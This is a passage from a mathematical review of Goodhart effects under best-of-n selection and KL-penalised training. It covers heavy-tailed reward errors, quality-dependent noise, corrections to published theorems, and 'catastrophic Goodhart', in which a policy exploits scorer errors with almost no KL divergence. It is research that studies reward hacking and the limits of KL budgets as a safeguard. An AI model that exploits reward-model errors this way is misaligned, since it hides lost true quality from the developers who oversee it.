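To turn this intuition into a proof, Kwa and colleagues write the average as a ratio of integrals:

E[V | U ≥ t] = ∫ v·f(v)·P(X > t − v) dv / ∫ f(v)·P(X > t − v) dv,

where f is the density of V. Each value v counts in proportion to how often it occurs and how often the error makes up the remaining t − v. They then choose a function h(t) that grows to infinity, but slowly, and divide the possible values of V into four regions.

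1. V is below −h(t). Such values are rare to begin with, and they need an even larger error than other outputs do. Because V has a finite mean, their contribution vanishes.
2. V is between −h(t) and h(t). The tail of X is so flat that P(X > t − v) hardly varies across this region. With the Pareto error above and t = 1,000, raising V from 0 to 10 makes an output only 3% more likely to reach the threshold. The distribution of V here stays almost as it was before selection.
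3. V is between h(t) and t − h(t). Both V and X are then moderately large. Subexponential errors make this much rarer than a single jump, by more than a factor of t, so the region contributes nothing in the limit even though V can be nearly as large as t.
4. V is above t − h(t), which means that true utility made the jump. The third assumption makes this too rare to matter.

Only the second region contributes in the limit. As h(t) grows, this region comes to include almost all of V's original distribution, and the average of V over it tends to E[V].

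### Three outcomes when true utility has a maximum

Many measures of quality are bounded. An answer is right or wrong, or a person rates it from 1 to 10. The light-tail theorem does not cover these cases, and Gui and colleagues filled the gap in October 2026. Their result depends on how steeply the error's density p falls, as measured by

ψ(x) = −(d/dx) log p(x).

Suppose ψ tends to a limit λ as x grows. Adding one unit to V reduces the error needed to explain a given score by one unit, and at extreme scores this multiplies the likelihood by about e^λ. Among outputs with an extreme score, each value v of true utility therefore has its original probability multiplied by e^(λv) and rescaled. The winner's expected true utility tends to

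m(λ) = E[V·e^(λV)] / E[e^(λV)].

When λ is zero, the weights are equal, so m(0) is the unselected mean. All the weight goes to the largest possible V when λ is infinite.

| Error distribution | ψ(x) for large x | Limit λ | Winner's expected true utility as n grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, standard deviation σ | x/σ² | Infinite | Tends to the best attainable value |
| Laplace, scale b | 1/b | 1/b | Levels off between the mean and the best value |
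| Student-t, ν degrees of freedom | about (ν + 1)/x | 0 | Returns to the unselected mean |

The Laplace distribution decays exponentially on both sides of zero. The Student-t is bell-shaped, but its tails fall only as a power of x, and fewer degrees of freedom make them heavier.

The error distribution also affects how quickly the winner's expected true utility approaches its limit as the number of candidates, n, grows. With a Laplace error, it approaches its plateau geometrically, so extra candidates soon add almost nothing. With a Gaussian error, the remaining shortfall shrinks more slowly than any power of n. With a Student-t error, the advantage over the reference model eventually shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/ν), which is faster when the tails are heavier.

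Gui and colleagues also identify exactly which independent errors can make expected true utility fall as the score rises. If the logarithm of the error's density is concave, meaning that it never curves upward, expected true utility never falls, for any distribution of V. For every other smooth enough density, some two-valued V makes expected true utility fall over some range of scores. Gaussian and Laplace errors meet the concavity condition, but Student-t errors do not.

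### An example with right and wrong answers

Let V be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, with even odds. A right answer scores s when its error is s − 1, and a wrong one when its error is s. Among answers that score s, the odds of being right are therefore p(s − 1)/p(s). For the three kinds of error these odds are:

- **Gaussian, standard deviation 1:** e^(s − ½), which grows without limit.
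- **Laplace, scale 1:** e, or about 2.72, at every score from 1 upward.
- **Student-t, 3 degrees of freedom:** [(3 + s²)/(3 + (s − 1)²)]², which peaks at s = (1 + √13)/2, or about 2.3, and then falls towards 1.

| Score | Chance of being right, Gaussian error | Laplace error | Student-t error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| 2.3 | 0.86 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.68 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.73 | 0.60 |
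| 50 | 1 (to 20 decimal places) | 0.73 | 0.52 |

At a score of 1, the three columns are close, with the Gaussian lowest. At a score of 50, an answer is almost certainly right under Gaussian error. Under Student-t error, the same score is barely more informative than a coin toss about whether the answer is right, because errors of 49 and 50 are almost equally likely.

Gui and colleagues calculate that best-of-n with the Student-t error works best at n = 11, where the winner is right about 73% of the time. That figure drops to 66% at n = 100, 58% at n = 1,000 and 52% at n = 100,000. Tripling the size of the errors makes selection help less but leaves the best n at 11. Changing the tail shifts the best n to 5 with one degree of freedom and to between 22 and 24 with five. A finite best n exists whenever the top scores lose all information about quality and some amount of selection beats a single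 draw.

### Weak and strong Goodhart's law

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, classify outcomes by the correlation between score and quality among the top-scoring fraction of outputs. They call the law weak when this correlation is near zero, because more selection is useless, and strong when it is negative, because more selection is harmful. All but one of their theorems assume that the error is independent of quality, and the power-law cases also assume finite variances.

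In their example of the weak law, the true utility V is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is exponential. Once the threshold passes 1, the correlation is exactly zero and the average true utility stops changing. It stays at 0.90 if the mean error is 0.1 and at 0.58 if the mean error is 1, compared with 0.5 without selection. The formula m(λ) gives both plateaus.

With a power-law error the correlation turns negative, as a Pareto distribution illustrates. If P(X > x) = 1/x³, errors that exceed x average 1.5x, so outputs that need a larger error to pass the threshold exceed it by more on average when they pass. With a threshold of 10, outputs with V = 0 need an error of at least 10, and those that pass have an average score of 15. Outputs with V = 1 need an error of at least 9, and those that pass have an average score of 14.5. Better outputs pass more often, but the worse ones that pass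 tend to score higher, so raising the threshold further increases their share of the outputs that pass.

"Harmful" here means worse than stopping earlier. As the threshold keeps rising, the negative correlation itself fades to zero and average true utility settles at its unselected mean, which is where Kwa and colleagues and Gui and colleagues also find it. Majka and El-Mhamdi later reserved "strong" for cases in which the goal falls to its minimum and moved independent heavy-tailed errors to "weak", so the same outcome has opposite labels in the two papers. Under their definition, independence rules out the strong law whenever V varies at all, because of the floor at the mean. (The one theorem in the 2024 paper that drives the goal towards minus infinity lets the error depend on quality.)

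Some details of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's 2024 paper need correction. When V and X both follow power laws, the paper reports a negative correlation whenever the error has the heavier tail. This result assumes that a constant in the formula is positive, which is true only if the exponent of V exceeds that of X by more than 1. When the gap is smaller, the correlation is positive, which agrees with the earlier example in which rare successes kept the average rising. The paper also sets the variance of a uniform goal to 1 when it is 1/12. It warns against selecting more narrowly than the top 49% when the correlation is 0.9, but this figure is best read as a rough illustration.

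El-Mhamdi and Hoang's simulation of a uniform goal with a log-normal error is harder to interpret. The average goal rose, fell, and then rose again to a new high. They warn that the computation may be unreliable, and they could not analyse the case mathematically. The heavy-tail theorem covers it because log-normal errors are subexponential and V is bounded, so the average must eventually return to 0.5.

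### Rare heavy tails

The limits above depend only on the far tail of the error, which is the part a developer is least likely to have seen. Suppose a reward model has heavy-tailed errors on a small fraction π of outputs, chosen without regard to quality, and Gaussian errors on the rest. Gui and colleagues prove that the winner's expected true utility returns to the unselected mean for every π above zero. An extreme score almost always comes from the heavy-tailed errors, because Gaussian errors are essentially never that large.

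At moderate n the rare component has almost no effect. The chance that n candidates include even one affected output is 1 − (1 − π)ⁿ, which is at most nπ. If none is affected, selection proceeds exactly as it would with Gaussian errors. The two curves therefore differ by at most

(best V − worst V) · nπ.

A similar bound, with δ in place of π, holds for any flaw that affects only the top fraction δ of scores, even without independence. The flaw is invisible while n is much smaller than 1/π in the first case or 1/δ in the second, and it may stay invisible at much larger n.

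In the example with right and wrong answers, let the error be a standard Gaussian, except that one output in a million has a Student-t error with 3 degrees of freedom. At n = 1,000, the Student-t errors can change the winner's chance of being right by at most 0.1 percentage points. At n = 1,000,000, the winner is still right about 99% of the time. At n = 1,000,000,000, about 1,000 answers have Student-t errors, one of them nearly always wins, and the winner is right only about 60% of the time.

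No experiment with a finite pool can therefore show that more selection will always be safe. For any curve measured up to some n, Gui and colleagues construct another that matches it arbitrarily closely over that range but later returns to the mean. They advise developers never to extrapolate a rising curve beyond the number of candidates tested. They also suggest estimating λ directly by plotting the logarithm of the fraction of low-quality outputs that score above each level. A steepening slope suggests a Gaussian-like tail, a constant slope an exponential one, and a flattening slope a heavy one. Like the curve, however, the plot can miss rare errors, since an error that affects one output in a million is unlikely to appear in a sample of 10,000.

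## Proofs when the scoring error depends on quality

If errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, selecting for a higher score keeps improving quality. Real reward models probably break the independence condition, since a scorer can overrate a wrong solution in ways that it cannot overrate a correct one. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample showing that independence cannot be replaced with the weaker condition that the score is right on average at every level of quality.

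Let the true utility V be a standard Gaussian. When V lies between −1 and 1, the score has a Gaussian error with mean 0 and variance 4, and otherwise the score is exact. The score is therefore unbiased, with light-tailed errors, at every level of quality. An output outside the band scores above 5 only if V itself exceeds 5, which happens about three times in ten million. An output inside the band scores above 5 if its error exceeds 5 − V, a threshold between 4 and 6, and about one in 190 of all outputs are in the band and meet it. Nearly every output that scores above 5 is therefore a mediocre one with a large positive error.

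Outputs that score above 1 have an average true utility of 0.74, while those that score above 4 average only 0.32. As the threshold rises further, the average increases again but approaches a limit of 1, whereas with independent errors it would grow without bound. (Kwa and colleagues give the limit as 0, but an output with V = 1 needs a smaller error to pass the threshold than one with V = 0, and at extreme thresholds this advantage outweighs the greater frequency of outputs near 0.) If the noisy band ran from −2 to −1 instead, the limit would be −1, which is worse than the reference model's average of 0. Selection can therefore do worse than a random draw even when the tails are light and the score is unbiased.

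Gao and colleagues observed falls in true utility. The open reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined, however, seemed to have light tails, which would rule out such falls if errors were also independent of quality. Kwa and colleagues suggest that errors depend on quality, which would account for both findings. But they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavy-tailed errors, or that a better search would find heavy tails in the open models.

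### Noise that varies with quality

Gui and colleagues prove a general result for Gaussian errors. Suppose true utility V has a minimum and a maximum, and the error at V = v has mean 0 and standard deviation σ(v), where σ is continuous and largest at a single value of v. As n grows, the winner's expected true utility tends to that value, even if it is the minimum.

The reason is visible in the logarithm of the probability density of a score s at quality v. Apart from a constant, it equals

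−s²/2σ(v)² + s·v/σ(v)² − v²/2σ(v)² − log σ(v).

The s² term depends on quality only through σ, the size of the noise. Quality has a direct effect only through the next term, which grows in proportion to s, so at a high enough score any difference in noise outweighs any difference in quality. If σ is the same for every output, the s² term is too. The s·v term then determines which outputs are selected, and selection tends to the best quality, as it does with independent errors.

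Gui and colleagues also simulated this case. V was uniform between −1.73 and 1.73, and the noise was about seven times larger at one end of the range than at the other. They tried six correlations between score and quality, with up to n = 512 candidates. True utility was highest at n = 512 for all six correlations when the best outputs had the most noise. When the worst outputs had the most noise, it peaked and then clearly fell at four of the six. At a correlation of 0.5, true utility peaked at n = 4 and then fell by 1.94, which left the winner worse than a random output. At a correlation of 0.8, it peaked at n = 32 and then fell by 0.60, even though the score ranked about 83% of pairs correctly. At 0.9 and 0.95, any decline would start beyond 512 candidates.

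Noise that grows towards the extremes of quality is not enough to make selection favour the worst output. If the error is proportional to V and the range is symmetric around zero, the best and worst outputs are equally noisy. Their s² terms are then equal, and the s·v term makes selection favour the best output. If the worst output is further from zero than the best, it has more noise and selection tends towards it.

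### A contest between correct and incorrect answers

For problems with a right answer, best-of-n succeeds exactly when the highest-scoring correct candidate outscores the highest-scoring incorrect one. Yano and colleagues analyse it by comparing these two top scores. If a fraction p of the model's answers are correct, n candidates include about np correct ones and n(1 − p) incorrect ones.

Adding a second candidate changes accuracy by

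p(1 − p)(2q − 1),

where q is the chance that a random correct answer outscores a random incorrect one. Suppose both kinds of answer have Gaussian scores, with mean μc and standard deviation σc for correct answers, and μw and σw for incorrect ones. The means then determine the effect of a second candidate, and the standard deviations determine what eventually happens:

| | Correct answers' scores vary more | Incorrect answers' scores vary more |
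|---|---|---|
| Correct answers have the higher mean | Accuracy rises towards 100% | Accuracy rises, then falls towards 0% |
| Incorrect answers have the higher mean | Accuracy falls, then rises towards 100% | Accuracy falls towards 0% |

Yano and colleagues collected scores from real reward models. Correct answers had a higher mean score, but the scores of incorrect answers often varied more. This combination leads to a downturn if the scores are Gaussian.

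Differences in tail shape matter even more than differences in spread. Gui and colleagues show that at extreme scores, nearly all answers are of whichever kind, correct or incorrect, has the heavier tail. If the tails have the same shape, the kind with the larger spread dominates, and the mean matters only if the spreads are also equal. Heavy-tailed scores can therefore be harmless, because accuracy still tends to 100% if correct answers have the heavier tail.

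Even then, an imperfect score is much less efficient than a perfect checker. The checker fails only when no candidate is correct, which happens with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = ½ and n = 20, this probability is about one in a million. Yano and colleagues find that when correct answers have the larger Gaussian spread, the error rate of best-of-n shrinks only as a power of n.

The most important case in practice is the one where accuracy rises and then falls. To estimate when the incorrect answers catch up, Yano and colleagues use the fact that the largest of n Gaussian draws is roughly μ + σ√(2 log n). Setting the two maxima equal gives

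μc + σc√(2 log n) = μw + σw√(2 log n),

and solving for n gives

n* = exp((μc − μw)² / (2(σw − σc)²)).

When correct answers score higher on average by 1 point, n* depends very strongly on how much more the incorrect answers' scores vary:

| σw − σc | n* |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | about 5 × 10²¹ |
| 0.3 | about 259 |
| 0.5 | about 7 |

With a difference of 0.1, accuracy still tends to zero in theory, but no real system would draw enough candidates for it to get close. With a difference of 0.5, incorrect answers catch up with correct ones after very few candidates.

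Yano and colleagues caution that n* gives only the rough scale of the best n, although it lay close to the optimum in their simulations. It can be far off. Suppose half of all answers are correct, with μc = 1, σc = 1, μw = 0 and σw = 1.3, so that n* is 259. Accuracy actually peaks at about 71% near n = 16, then falls to 64% at n = 259 and 43% at n = 10,000. A developer who treated n* as a safe limit here would generate about 16 times too many answers. Accuracy declines long before the correct and wrong maxima become equal, because it starts to fall as soon as a higher winning score makes the winner less likely to be correct, even if the winner is still more likely to be correct than wrong. The maxima also become equal later than the formula suggests, at a little over n = 3,000, because √(2 log n) overstates how large Gaussian maxima are at these sizes.

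### How many times true utility can turn

Let Q(u) be the average true utility of reference-model outputs at score quantile u, and let T(n) be the winner's expected true utility, which depends only on Q and n, whatever the errors look like. Gui and colleagues show that one more candidate changes T by

T(n + 1) − T(n) = ∫ uⁿ(1 − u) dQ(u).

A new candidate matters only if it beats the current best, and the expected gain is then the change in Q from the current best's quantile to the new candidate's. The factor uⁿ(1 − u) is the probability that the current best lies below u and the new candidate above it. It is largest at u = n/(n + 1), so the effect of adding a hundredth candidate depends mainly on whether Q is rising or falling around the 99th percentile.

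Gui and colleagues prove that T has no more turning points than Q. When Q has a single peak, at quantile c, the argument starts by dividing the formula by cⁿ. This keeps its sign but replaces uⁿ with (u/c)ⁿ, which shrinks as n grows if u is below c and increases if u is above c. The gains from the rising part of Q therefore shrink relative to the losses from the falling part. Once an extra candidate stops helping, no later one helps either, so the first n at which accuracy stops improving is the best n overall. For a Q with more turns, Gui and colleagues adapt the argument for Descartes' rule of signs, which says that a polynomial has at most as many positive roots as its coefficients have sign changes.

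T can have fewer turning points than Q. When scores are Gaussian with unequal spreads, the log-odds that an answer is correct are a quadratic function of its score, so Q turns exactly once. Best-of-n may or may not turn as well, depending on whether adding a second candidate helps. This proves that the four patterns in the table above are the only ones possible for Gaussian scores with unequal means and spreads.

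Khalaf and colleagues claim something stronger in a theorem they call the inevitability of reward hacking. As printed, it says that under best-of-n any bounded, non-negative true utility either changes in one direction only or has exactly one peak or trough. This is false. Let Q be 1 for scores between the 50th and 90th percentiles and for those above the 99.9th, and 0 everywhere else. Then

T(n) = 0.9ⁿ − 0.5ⁿ + 1 − 0.999ⁿ.

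| n | 1 | 3 | 45 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T(n) | 0.401 | 0.607 | 0.053 | 0.632 |

True utility rises, falls almost to zero, and then rises to a new high. Khalaf and colleagues' proof wrongly applies a theorem about averaging one fixed function under a changing distribution, but the function they average also changes with n. Their conclusion still holds if Q has at most one turning point.

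Developers cannot assume that condition holds. Even if Q has a single peak for every prompt, the average over prompts may have several, for example when easy prompts peak at low quantiles and hard prompts at high ones. A search for the best n that assumes a single peak could then settle on the wrong peak. Reward hacking is not inevitable under the corrected theorem, which still allows steady improvement.

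Khalaf and colleagues also use the slope of Q at its two ends to predict which of the four patterns will occur. The slope at the top, if it isn't zero, determines whether true utility rises or falls at large n. But the effect of a second candidate depends on the slope over the whole range, most of all in the middle, so the slope at the bottom doesn't determine it. Suppose Q climbs from 0.9 to 1 over the lowest tenth of scores and then falls steadily to 0.1. The rule predicts that true utility will rise and then fall, but it drops from 0.59 with one candidate to 0.43 with two and keeps falling.

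### Weak, strong and benign Goodhart without independence

Majka and El-Mhamdi call Goodhart's law benign if expected true utility tends to its maximum as the score threshold rises, weak if it stays below some level short of the maximum, and strong if it falls to its minimum. They work out two cases in which true utility V and scoring error X are dependent.

In one, V and X are jointly Gaussian, with variances a and b and covariance c. For a high threshold t,

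E[V | U > t] ≈ t·(a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that a is greater than b, which makes the fraction positive, so true utility grows without bound and the law is benign. They conclude that dependence does not change the nature of the effect when both V and X have light tails. That conclusion is too broad because their model is a joint Gaussian distribution, in which the average error can shift with quality but the spread of the errors cannot. In Gui and colleagues' proof, the spread does vary with quality, and Gaussian errors can drive true utility to its minimum. This result meets Majka and El-Mhamdi's own definition of the strong law, even though the tails are light.

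Their analysis also shows why it matters whether one measures selection by a threshold or by n. With a = 1 and b = 0.5, average true utility above a high threshold t is about 0.67t if c = 0, 0.78t if c = −0.3 and 0.62t if c = 0.3. Negative covariance thus raises the average above a fixed high threshold, but it also makes high scores rarer, and best-of-n depends only on ranks. At n = 100 the order is reversed, and the winner's average true utility is 2.05 for c = 0, 1.85 for c = −0.3 and 2.25 for c = 0.3.

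In Majka and El-Mhamdi's other case, quality V follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and the error X tends to be larger when V is smaller. Overall, the errors follow a Pareto distribution. In one version, P(X > x) = 1/x² for x ≥ 1, and X² − 1 is exponential with mean 1/V at each value of V. An output with very low quality can receive an enormous score, while a good output's score is close to its true quality plus a constant.

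| Score threshold | Share of outputs above it | Their average true utility |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 1 |
| 5 | 6% | 1.7 |
| 7 | 2.3% | 0.8 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.14 |
| 20 | 0.25% | 0.0025 |

Moderate selection helps because some outputs pass the threshold on true utility. As the threshold rises, these become much rarer than outputs with huge errors, and the huge errors belong mostly to the worst outputs. The average true utility of the selected outputs therefore tends to 0, the minimum. If the errors had the same distribution but were independent of quality, the average would return to 1.

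Majka and El-Mhamdi also find that true utility falls faster as the threshold rises if the error has a lighter tail. This seems to contradict the usual warning about heavy tails, but it too results from measuring by thresholds. With a lighter tail, a smaller fraction of outputs passes a given threshold. In their family of examples, the average true utility of the top-scoring fraction f of outputs is about f once f is small enough, whatever the tail's exponent, so a lighter tail doesn't make true utility fall faster as n increases in best-of-n.

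*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that strong Goodhart is plausibly the default when developers optimise general-purpose AI systems hard enough. These proofs do not support that claim for selection, because the outcome depends on whether the most extreme errors occur on bad, mediocre or good outputs. Developers have to measure which of these is the case.

### When the effect is extremal

The jointly Gaussian case is not extremal Goodhart, because expected true utility rises by the same amount for each extra point of score, however high the score. If Q rises over most of its range and then falls, the relation between score and true utility clearly does change. But a fall in Q is not enough to identify an extremal effect, since independent Student-t noise can also make Q fall. It is more useful to ask whether the top-scoring outputs are of a kind that the score measures differently, or ordinary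 outputs whose scoring errors happened to be high.

Suppose again that the mean gap is 1 and the spreads are 1 for correct answers and 1.3 for incorrect ones. Suppose also that all this spread comes from a language-model judge that scores the same answer differently each time and is less consistent on incorrect answers. The top-scoring incorrect answers are then ordinary ones that happened to score high, so the effect is regressional. Averaging four scores per answer would halve both spreads and raise n* from 259 to more than 4 billion.

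Now suppose the judge is perfectly consistent, and the scores of incorrect answers vary more because some of those answers have a feature the judge overrates, such as a confident but false proof. Averaging repeated scores would change nothing, and n* would stay at 259. "Extremal" is the right name for this effect because selection has reached a kind of answer on which the score no longer tracks quality. Scores and correctness can have exactly the same joint distribution in both situations, so a proof about that distribution cannot distinguish the two effects, though scoring the same answers again can.

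## Proofs about KL budgets under heavy-tailed error

A developer who cannot tell which high scores are errors can still limit how far the system moves from the reference model. A KL budget sets this limit by capping the KL divergence between the two, and the developer hopes the reward model stays accurate within it. The divergence is infinite if the system produces an output that the reference model never produces, and it is large if the system makes a very rare output common. Turning a one-in-a-million output into the only output gives a divergence of log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats. Beirami and colleagues add that a small divergence implies that the system has kept most of the reference model's abilities.

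But KL divergence is an average over outputs, so an event that stays rare adds little to it. Making the same one-in-a-million output appear 1% of the time gives a KL divergence of only 0.08 nats, less than half that of best-of-2. If that output's score is merely high, the average score hardly changes. With heavy-tailed scores, however, some rarer output always has a score so extreme that even a tiny probability of it dominates the average.

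### How a small divergence can buy a large average

Kwa and colleagues prove that if Q is a heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, a distribution can have an arbitrarily large mean while staying arbitrarily close to Q in KL divergence. For any target M and any ε > 0, some distribution P has a mean above M and a KL divergence from Q below ε.

1. Choose a number c, which will be the minimum increase in the mean, and a threshold t larger than c.
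2. Multiply the probability of every outcome above t by the same factor, so that these outcomes have a total probability of c/t. Scale down the other outcomes so that everything still sums to 1.
3. Outcomes above t average more than t, so they contribute more than (c/t)·t = c to the new mean. The other outcomes contribute almost as much as before. In the limit of large t, the mean therefore rises by at least c.
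4. The ratio of new to old probability takes only two values, one on each side of t, so the divergence is

(1 − c/t)·log[(1 − c/t)/Q(X ≤ t)] + (c/t)·log[(c/t)/Q(X > t)].

5. The first term vanishes as t grows, because 1 − c/t and Q(X ≤ t) both approach 1. The second term is at most (c/t)·log[1/Q(X > t)].
6. Because Q is heavy-tailed, Q(X > t) eventually exceeds e^(−at) for every a > 0. The second term is then less than (c/t)·at = ac. Since a can be as small as one likes, the divergence tends to zero.

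The Pareto distribution with P(X > x) = 1/x³ for x ≥ 1 has mean 1.5, and its outcomes above a threshold t average 1.5t. If t is large and the probability of exceeding it is raised to c/t, with c = 10, the mean rises by about (10/t) × 1.5t = 15.

| Threshold t | New probability of exceeding t | New mean | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 16.4 | 1.06 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 16.5 | 0.15 |
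| 10,000 | 0.1% | 16.5 | 0.020 |
| 100,000 | 0.01% | 16.5 | 0.0024 |

Each tenfold increase in t makes the extreme outcomes ten times less frequent and ten times larger, so the mean stays the same. The KL divergence falls almost tenfold, because the logarithm in the second term grows slowly. Best-of-n selecting directly for these Pareto values would need far more KL divergence to reach the same mean of 16.5, about 6.5 nats with about 1,800 candidates.

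The mean can also grow while the divergence shrinks. Kwa and colleagues illustrate this with a Student-t distribution by giving outcomes above t a probability of t^(−0.8) instead of c/t. With the Pareto distribution and t = 10 billion, the same probability formula gives a mean of about 150 and a divergence of half a millionth of a nat.

An exponential distribution with mean 1 does not allow this. Its log[1/Q(X > t)] equals t, so the second term tends to c instead of zero. Multiplying each probability by e^(θx) for some θ > 0 and rescaling raises the mean with the least KL divergence. For the exponential, this gives another exponential with a higher mean m and a KL divergence of m − 1 − log m. Reaching a mean of 16.5 requires at least 12.7 nats, more than 5,000 times the last entry in the table. Raising the mean of a standard Gaussian by 15 requires 112.5 nats.

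Researchers on decision-making under uncertainty already knew of this weakness. They study the largest expected loss among all distributions within a given KL divergence r of a reference distribution, a problem that *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2024) treats in general. For a Gaussian loss with mean μ and standard deviation σ, this maximum is μ + σ√(2r). For heavy-tailed models, *What's in a ball?* (2015) calls KL divergence "too liberal" because even an arbitrarily small divergence allows alternatives with infinite expected values. For example, suppose we replace 1% of a Pareto distribution with a second Pareto distribution whose tail is 1/x and whose mean is therefore infinite. The second distribution is 0.90 nats from the first, so the mixture is at most 0.009 nats from the first, but the mixture's mean is also infinite.

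### From scores to language models

The theorem is about a distribution of numbers, but a language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and developers usually measure its divergence token by token. Kwa and colleagues therefore show that some language-model policy (a rule that gives the probability of each next token) produces the distribution they need.

The proof first reweights complete outputs by a factor that depends only on the score. The KL divergence between two distributions of outputs is the divergence between their score distributions plus the average divergence among outputs with the same score. The reweighting leaves the relative probabilities of equally scored outputs unchanged, so the second term is zero and the KL divergence between the reweighted and original outputs equals the divergence between their score distributions.

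The reweighted distribution then defines a policy, which gives each possible next token its probability under that distribution, given the text so far. The product of these probabilities over an output's tokens is the output's probability under the reweighted distribution. The divergence of the whole output is the sum of the divergences at its tokens, so a small total also means a small divergence per token. Therefore, if the reference model's scores are heavy-tailed with a finite mean, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average score with an arbitrarily small divergence.

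The proof assumes that the score depends only on the finished text and that adding a token has a predictable effect. Both assumptions hold for an ordinary chatbot answer, but the proof does not cover an agent whose actions have random effects on its surroundings.

### What a KL budget guarantees with light tails

With light tails, a small divergence does limit the average. For any quantity V and any λ > 0,

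E_P[V] ≤ (1/λ)·(KL(P‖Q) + log E_Q[e^(λV)]).

This follows because the divergence between P and the version of Q reweighted by e^(λV) cannot be negative. If the last expectation is finite for some λ > 0, as it is for standard light-tailed distributions, then bounding the divergence bounds the mean. Choosing smaller λ as the divergence shrinks shows that the possible increase in the mean shrinks too. Mroueh gives explicit bounds. If the tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the mean can rise by at most σ√(2·KL), whatever the algorithm. Somewhat heavier tails, such as the exponential's, add a term to the bound proportional to the divergence.

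Kwa and colleagues combine the heavy-tailed and light-tailed results. Suppose the error X makes the proxy score heavy-tailed while the true utility V is light-tailed. Some policies then have an average score that grows without limit while their KL divergence from the reference model tends to zero. Because the divergence tends to zero, so does any gain in average true utility over the reference model. This is called catastrophic Goodhart, and it does not require X and V to be independent.

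They also claim that if V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper bound, then the best policy under a KL penalty achieves unlimited true utility as the penalty weakens. Their printed proof is circular, because its last step assumes that average true utility tends to infinity. A direct argument gives the result under a stronger condition. Let β be the weight of the penalty, so that the policy maximises the average of U minus β times the divergence. The best policy multiplies the probability of each output by

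e^(U/β)/Z, where Z = E[e^(U/β)].

Since U = V + X, the numerator is e^(V/β)·e^(X/β), and independence splits Z in the same way. V and X therefore remain independent under the new policy, and the average true utility is

E[V·e^(V/β)]/E[e^(V/β)].

The error does not appear in this formula, so at a given β it does not change the average true utility, though it does change how much divergence the policy uses. As β falls to zero, the weights concentrate on the largest values of V, and the average grows without limit if V is unbounded above. With a cap on divergence instead of a fixed penalty, the error does affect true utility, because part of the allowed divergence goes toward increasing the error. If V and X are standard Gaussians, the policy reaches an average true utility of 1.90 with a budget of 3.62 nats, slightly more than the 1.77 that best-of-100 reaches at the same divergence.

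These results require the normalising constant Z to be finite. With Gaussian errors, Z is finite at every β, but with exponential errors of mean 1, it is finite only when β is greater than 1. At β = 1 or below, the objective has no maximum, so the theorem as stated needs a stronger condition than light-tailed error. Suppose V is a standard Gaussian and X is exponential with mean 1. A budget of 0.43 nats raises average true utility from 0 to 0.5 and average error from 1 to 2. A budget of 7.1 nats raises them to 0.9 and 10. Average true utility stays below 1 at any budget, which is also its ceiling for these distributions when the system selects by a score threshold. With heavy-tailed errors, Z is infinite at every β, so the objective has no maximum however strong the KL penalty is.

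### Three different claims about harm

When the proxy score is heavy-tailed and true utility is light-tailed, the score can rise without any gain in true utility. The system is then no better than the reference model despite its higher score, but it need not be worse. In the Pareto example with t = 100,000, only one output in 10,000 comes from the extreme group, and the rest are ordinary.

A bound on KL divergence fails to bound expected harm only if harm itself is heavy-tailed under the reference model, as financial losses might be for a trading agent. The theorem then applies with harm in place of the score, and 0.0024 nats is enough to raise average harm from 1.5 to 16.5. The policies that raise the score also raise harm only if the most harmful outputs have extreme scores. In a reply to a reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online post that presents the theorem,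 one of its authors says that KL divergence places essentially no restriction on the expected value of anything heavy-tailed. True utility can therefore fall without limit on average if its lower tail is heavy, even when its upper tail is light.

Harm that always lies between 0 and 1 behaves differently. An example is the probability that an answer contains dangerous instructions. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits the increase in its average to

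√(KL/2).

At 0.0024 nats, the probability of a harmful answer can rise by at most 3.5 percentage points, and at 0.15 nats by at most 27. The inequality gives no useful limit from 2 nats upward, where the limit reaches 100 points. Even a small limit in percentage points allows large relative increases in rare harms. If the reference model gives a harmful answer once in a million outputs, a policy 0.0024 nats away could give one about once in 2,100.

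### Whether optimisation would find such a policy

The theorem shows that policies with high scores, little divergence and no gain in true utility exist, but not that training or selection leads to them. Kwa and colleagues call these policies one family of high-scoring policies among others. They think that under an ordinary KL penalty, the score and the divergence are more likely to both grow, which may allow true utility to grow as well.

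They expect a worse outcome for some other objectives. Suppose the system's objective is a bounded function of the average score, minus the divergence. A policy can get arbitrarily close to the maximum with an enormous score and almost no divergence. A substantial divergence lowers the objective by more than any extra score can make up. Every nearly optimal policy therefore stays close to the reference model and, if true utility is light-tailed, gains almost no true utility.

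A hard cap on divergence is closer to practice, since developers often adjust the penalty during training to keep divergence near a target. Kwa and colleagues argue informally that true utility probably stays near the reference level under a cap too. They imagine a system that can vary the quality of its answers, how often it exploits the scorer, and how severely. Once exploitation accounts for most of the score, the score drops little if the system uses less of its divergence budget on quality.

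An exact calculation supports them. Let true utility V be a standard Gaussian, let the error be independent of it, and limit the KL divergence to 1 nat. If the error is also a standard Gaussian, the highest-scoring policy raises average true utility by 1. If the error instead follows the Pareto distribution above, capped at 1,000, the highest-scoring policy raises the average score by about 60 but average true utility by only about 0.02. This happens even though the error is capped, so bounding a reward is not enough by itself, and the bound also has to be low relative to what the KL budget allows. Kwa and colleagues also warn that clipping can distort a reward whose extremes are real, as when a trading agent learns to ignore huge gains and losses.

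Training may not find the highest-scoring policy. In this example, one in a billion of the reference model's outputs has an error of 1,000. A training run that samples a few million outputs would probably never produce one, so it could not reinforce one. A reader of the online post pointed out that if such outputs did appear in training and influenced it enough to change the policy, their scores would be easy to spot as outliers. The post had said that it could be impossible to tell such a policy from the reference model by watching its outputs, and its author changed "impossible" to "difficult". The author still worried about future training methods that optimise more effectively or work in ways people cannot inspect.

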